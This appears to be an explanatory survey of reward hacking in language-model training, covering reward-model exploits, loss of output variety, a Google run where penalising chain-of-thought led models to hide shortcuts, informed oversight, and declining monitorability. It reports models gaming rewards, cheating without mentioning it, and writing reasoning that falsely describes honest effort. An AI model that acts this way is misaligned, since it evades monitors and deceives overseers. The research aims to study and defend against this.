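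Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers further reduced both sycophancy and gaming, but the Auditor, which learned from the same attacks, did better still. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the language model can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. This explanation is doubtful because they froze the Auditor before using it, so the reward and the Auditor together were also a fixed score that the language model could exploit. More likely, the Auditor did better because it had trained against a Hacker trained to evade it, or because a separate classifier on the activations can express a distinction that ordinary retraining fails to learn. Training a language model for longer against the frozen Auditor would test how durable the improvement is.

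The Auditor also works best on the kinds of exploit it trained on. After training on sycophancy, it detected needlessly long answers fairly well, and after training on long answers, it detected sycophancy fairly well. But transfer between those exploits and cheating on programming tests was weak, with success rates of 55 to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. The Hacker's exploits transferred more easily. When it trained only on programming, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

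The same activations can also show which features a reward favours. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from a trained language model whose reward model is unavailable. Rearranging the formula for the penalised optimum gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

so the difference between the trained model and its starting version reveals the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. They train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group that also contains answers from the starting model. The scores this network learned had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the actual reward.

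They then use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, to break each score into contributions from these features. If a feature contributes much more than usual to the scores of known examples of reward hacking, they remove it from the reward or turn it into a penalty and train the language model again. This reduced hacking and kept the model's abilities within 3% of the original. The features also detected hacked answers better than a threshold on the reward did, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 compared with 0.58 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it can't find an exploit that nobody has noticed.

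### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally. Suppose 55% of people prefer one of them. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2. If the starting model uses both words equally often, the model trained with $\beta = 1$ uses the preferred word 55% of the time, which matches people's preferences. With $\beta = 0.05$, it uses that word 98% of the time.

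The result about equal rewards is fragile, because a real reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, and dividing by a small $\beta$ turns a trivial difference into a large one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that common settings make a narrow distribution the correct solution to the training objective. Exact ties don't restore variety either, because a good answer that was rare in the starting model stays rare compared with other answers of equal reward.

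*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the divergence penalty prevents collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, but that probability could still be one in a billion.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured when variety disappears during the training of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change in variety at each stage over 15 tasks, as a share of the original model's variety. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

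| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think, reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | (none) | (none) | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, which probably explains its larger drop. Preference training removed a further 23% in the Instruct version.

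Reinforcement learning harmed variety much less than the formula for the optimum would suggest. The Think version had no divergence penalty at that stage, so the optimum would contain only answers with the highest reward. Its variety rose slightly instead, so training evidently stopped far from the optimum. There were exceptions, such as one set of school mathematics problems on which reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original variety from the Instruct version.

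Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. No such check is possible for creative writing, where the original model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones and the trained models' to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories over 97% of the time. Rating stories individually does not measure how similar they are to each other, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that standard training measurements seldom include variety.

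*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the text they should imitate, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. They choose a good answer $z$ that the starting model gives often, and raise the reward of any rarer good answer $y$ to

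$$r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The extra term cancels the starting model's preference for $z$, so the optimum gives both answers the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues obtained better and more varied answers in experiments with language models and models that design molecules. But the method uses the reward to decide which answers are good, so it would also promote rare answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

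A stronger divergence penalty is simpler, but its effect depends on the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards a few answers, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the penalty with replay, which keeps training the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On a planning task where the starting model already gave varied answers, a strong penalty preserved more variety than replay (0.93 against 0.56, on a scale up to 1) and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same penalty cut the share of problems solved to 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

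## A penalty applied to a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text often shows that a model took a shortcut, such as copying a test's expected outputs into a program. Developers therefore use a *monitor*, usually a second language model, to check the reasoning for evidence of shortcuts. A monitor that is not used in training is a held-out critic. Once its verdict affects the reward, the model can also learn to improve the verdict by changing only its written reasoning.

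*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly acting on the model's written reasoning. No production model came from the run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
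|---|---|
| Characteristics of solutions that are associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Terms related to hacking | down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first measure is based on the solutions, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. It is still indirect, because a solution can have a suspicious characteristic for an innocent reason.

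### Fewer shortcuts or fewer mentions

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 programming tasks and takes a shortcut on 100 of them. Its reasoning mentions 90 of the shortcuts, and a critic subtracts points for each mention. After training, the critic finds 36 mentions, 60% fewer. The last two rows below show two ways this could happen.

| Model | Shortcuts | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Unmentioned share |
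|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After, conduct changed | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| After, only the mentions changed | 100 | 36 | 64 | 64% |

If $h$ is the rate of shortcuts and $s$ is the share that go unmentioned, the critic measures only $h(1-s)$, the rate of shortcuts that are mentioned. This quantity drops when $h$ falls or when $s$ rises, and the critic can't distinguish the two. A rise in $s$ is a blind direction because it improves the score without changing the solutions.

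To tell whether the model's conduct changed or only what its reasoning mentions, an investigator has to check solutions without relying on the reasoning. Among 200 solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut, we would expect about one to take a shortcut if the conduct had changed and about 13 if only the mentions had. Even an imperfect check can distinguish the two cases. If it catches 70% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 2% of honest solutions, it flags 47 of the 1,000 solutions in the first case and 88 in the second. The check would mislead the investigator if training had also shifted the model towards shortcuts it tends to miss.

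The rewards explain why training might change whether the model mentions its shortcuts. Suppose a solution that passes its tests earns 1 point and loses 0.8 if the model mentions a shortcut. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and shortcuts always pass. An honest attempt then scores 0.3 on average, a mentioned shortcut scores 0.2, and an unmentioned shortcut scores 1. The penalty makes honest attempts score higher than mentioned shortcuts, as its designers would want, but unmentioned shortcuts score higher than both. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, and about one in nine shortcuts went unmentioned at the start of Google's run.

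### What Google's run can establish

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the suspicious characteristics, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. In that case, the number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

Open shortcuts therefore fell by only about 10%, which can't fully explain the 61% fall in hacking terms. The model may have used fewer words about each shortcut. It may also have stopped mentioning shortcuts that it considered and rejected, because a penalty on certain words would also punish reasoning that argues against cheating. In that case, a monitor would also lose the ability to see when the model had rejected a shortcut.

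Google compared the run with a similar one "after thought visibility was removed", which presumably means that the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty reduced mentions in the first run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because it covers only mentions, and models often take more shortcuts as they train on a reward that shortcuts can earn.

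The comparison also includes only two runs. Google analysed an existing run, so the two may differ in ways other than the penalty, and training runs can differ by chance alone. A planned experiment would repeat both versions with several random seeds and count both shortcuts and mentions in each. The effect could easily differ in size in a larger model or with a different penalty.

OpenAI's earlier study, *CoT Monitoring* (2025), makes it less likely that the fall in mentions was a fluke. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when OpenAI penalised a model's reasoning in training, the model cheated less often but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating. The penalty evidently changed some of that model's conduct, whereas Google's measure of conduct got worse. In both cases, mentions of cheating became a poor guide to how much cheating remained.

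Reasoning can also become misleading without a penalty for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When the researchers added a penalty for diverging from the starting model, the model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning falsely described an effort to solve the problem. Perhaps the divergence penalty kept the reasoning close to the starting model's usual text, which would seldom discuss cheating. A high share of unmentioned shortcuts therefore isn't enough to show that a penalty on mentions caused it, which is why Google's comparison run matters.

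Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### When an output does not show how it was made

The solutions in Google's run contained signs of shortcuts that an investigator could look for. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a harder case, which he called the *informed oversight problem*. An overseer wants an AI system to make original art but can't distinguish original art from plagiarism. Whether a picture is acceptable depends on whether the system invented or copied it, so looking harder at the picture may not help.

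Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page on a website of explanatory articles, states a condition under which oversight works. An agent produces an output $y$ whose true value is $U(y)$, and the overseer gives it a reward $B(y)$. The reward must be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent, which means roughly that nothing the agent knows would let it predict the overseer's errors:

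$$\mathbb{E}[B(y) \mid \text{what the agent knows}] = \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid \text{what the agent knows}]$$

If this holds for every possible output, the output with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value, so the agent has no reason to prefer any other.

Plagiarism violates the condition. Suppose an original picture is worth 10 and a copied one 0. The overseer believes that 80% of pictures like this one are original, so it gives each of them a reward of 8. An agent that knows it copied the picture can predict that the reward is 8 too high. The overseer's rewards are right on average, but original work earns nothing extra, so the agent does better by copying if copying takes less effort.

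Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help the overseer. Arbital's example is an agent that fills in part of a Sudoku grid, which is valuable if it belongs to some full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part is valuable. In this case, the agent can prove that it is by showing the rest of its solution.

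Another of Arbital's examples has no such remedy. The overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but can't detect the messages, just as CycleGAN's discriminator may have missed the photographs hidden in its maps. A commenter on the page points out that an agent could prove a picture contains a message by decoding it, but that there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The commenter asks how an overseer could get an agent to supply the arguments against its own output.

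Christiano later described the requirement as the overseer knowing the facts the agent knows, which is less than understanding everything the agent does. Suppose the overseer knows these facts, and the agent chooses one action over another because it expects a higher reward. We then have no reason to trust the agent's view over the overseer's, because the overseer's judgement already takes account of everything the agent could have used to judge better.

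This condition is hard to meet because nobody writes an agent's knowledge down. Training adjusts the agent's parameters until its actions work well, and the agent may pick up patterns that nobody has noticed. The overseer could study the same data, but Christiano acknowledged that nothing guarantees it would find the same patterns. The overseer could instead examine the agent's internal computation, but Arbital objects that this requires understanding the particular agent's architecture, and that a more general solution would be better.

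Christiano also considered rewarding the agent for explanations. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes this as training the agent to choose an action and an explanation that together maximise the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders sees a problem when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. If a copied picture scores 8 without an explanation and 0 with an honest one, the agent gains from honesty only if the explanation earns a bonus of more than 8. But with a bonus that large, as the comment on Arbital's page points out, the agent may choose actions because there is a lot to explain about them, whether or not the actions are good.

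Google's accidental penalty was a more extreme version of the problem Saunders described. An honest account of a shortcut lowered the reward, and no bonus made up for it.

### How informative written reasoning remains

Written reasoning seems to answer Arbital's objection, since a monitor can read it without any information about the model's architecture. According to Naru News, OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access only to a model's actions caught 60% of cases of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also had the reasoning caught 95%.

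But a model's reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In an Anthropic experiment from the same year, also described by Naru News, researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only a quarter of the time on average. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded that monitoring written reasoning was promising but imperfect, and possibly fragile. They asked developers to consider how decisions made in building a model would affect this monitoring.

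In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave some reassuring evidence that leading models had little ability to control what their reasoning contained. But Cheng notes that at least one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew when the model came out because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

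By November the company expected monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning and their ability to control what their reasoning contains. The first improved as models became better at predicting text and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is reasonable because a model may be able to leave something out of its reasoning and still normally include it.

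Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support the same conclusion. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. One test used mathematics problems rated by how long they would take a strong student. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working, while earlier models could only solve those rated at about 6 minutes (凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). If a model can do that much without writing, a short and innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

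Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning $C$ for being informative about the model's own output $Y$. The measure is their mutual information,

$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the reasoning is known. This resembles the bonus that Christiano considered, but it is calculated without a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning nobody had degraded, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

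Mutual information can also miss important omissions. A chain of thought that contained a draft of the final program would predict that program almost perfectly, even without any mention that the program was a shortcut. The improvement in what monitors could detect is therefore better evidence for the method than a rise in mutual information would be.
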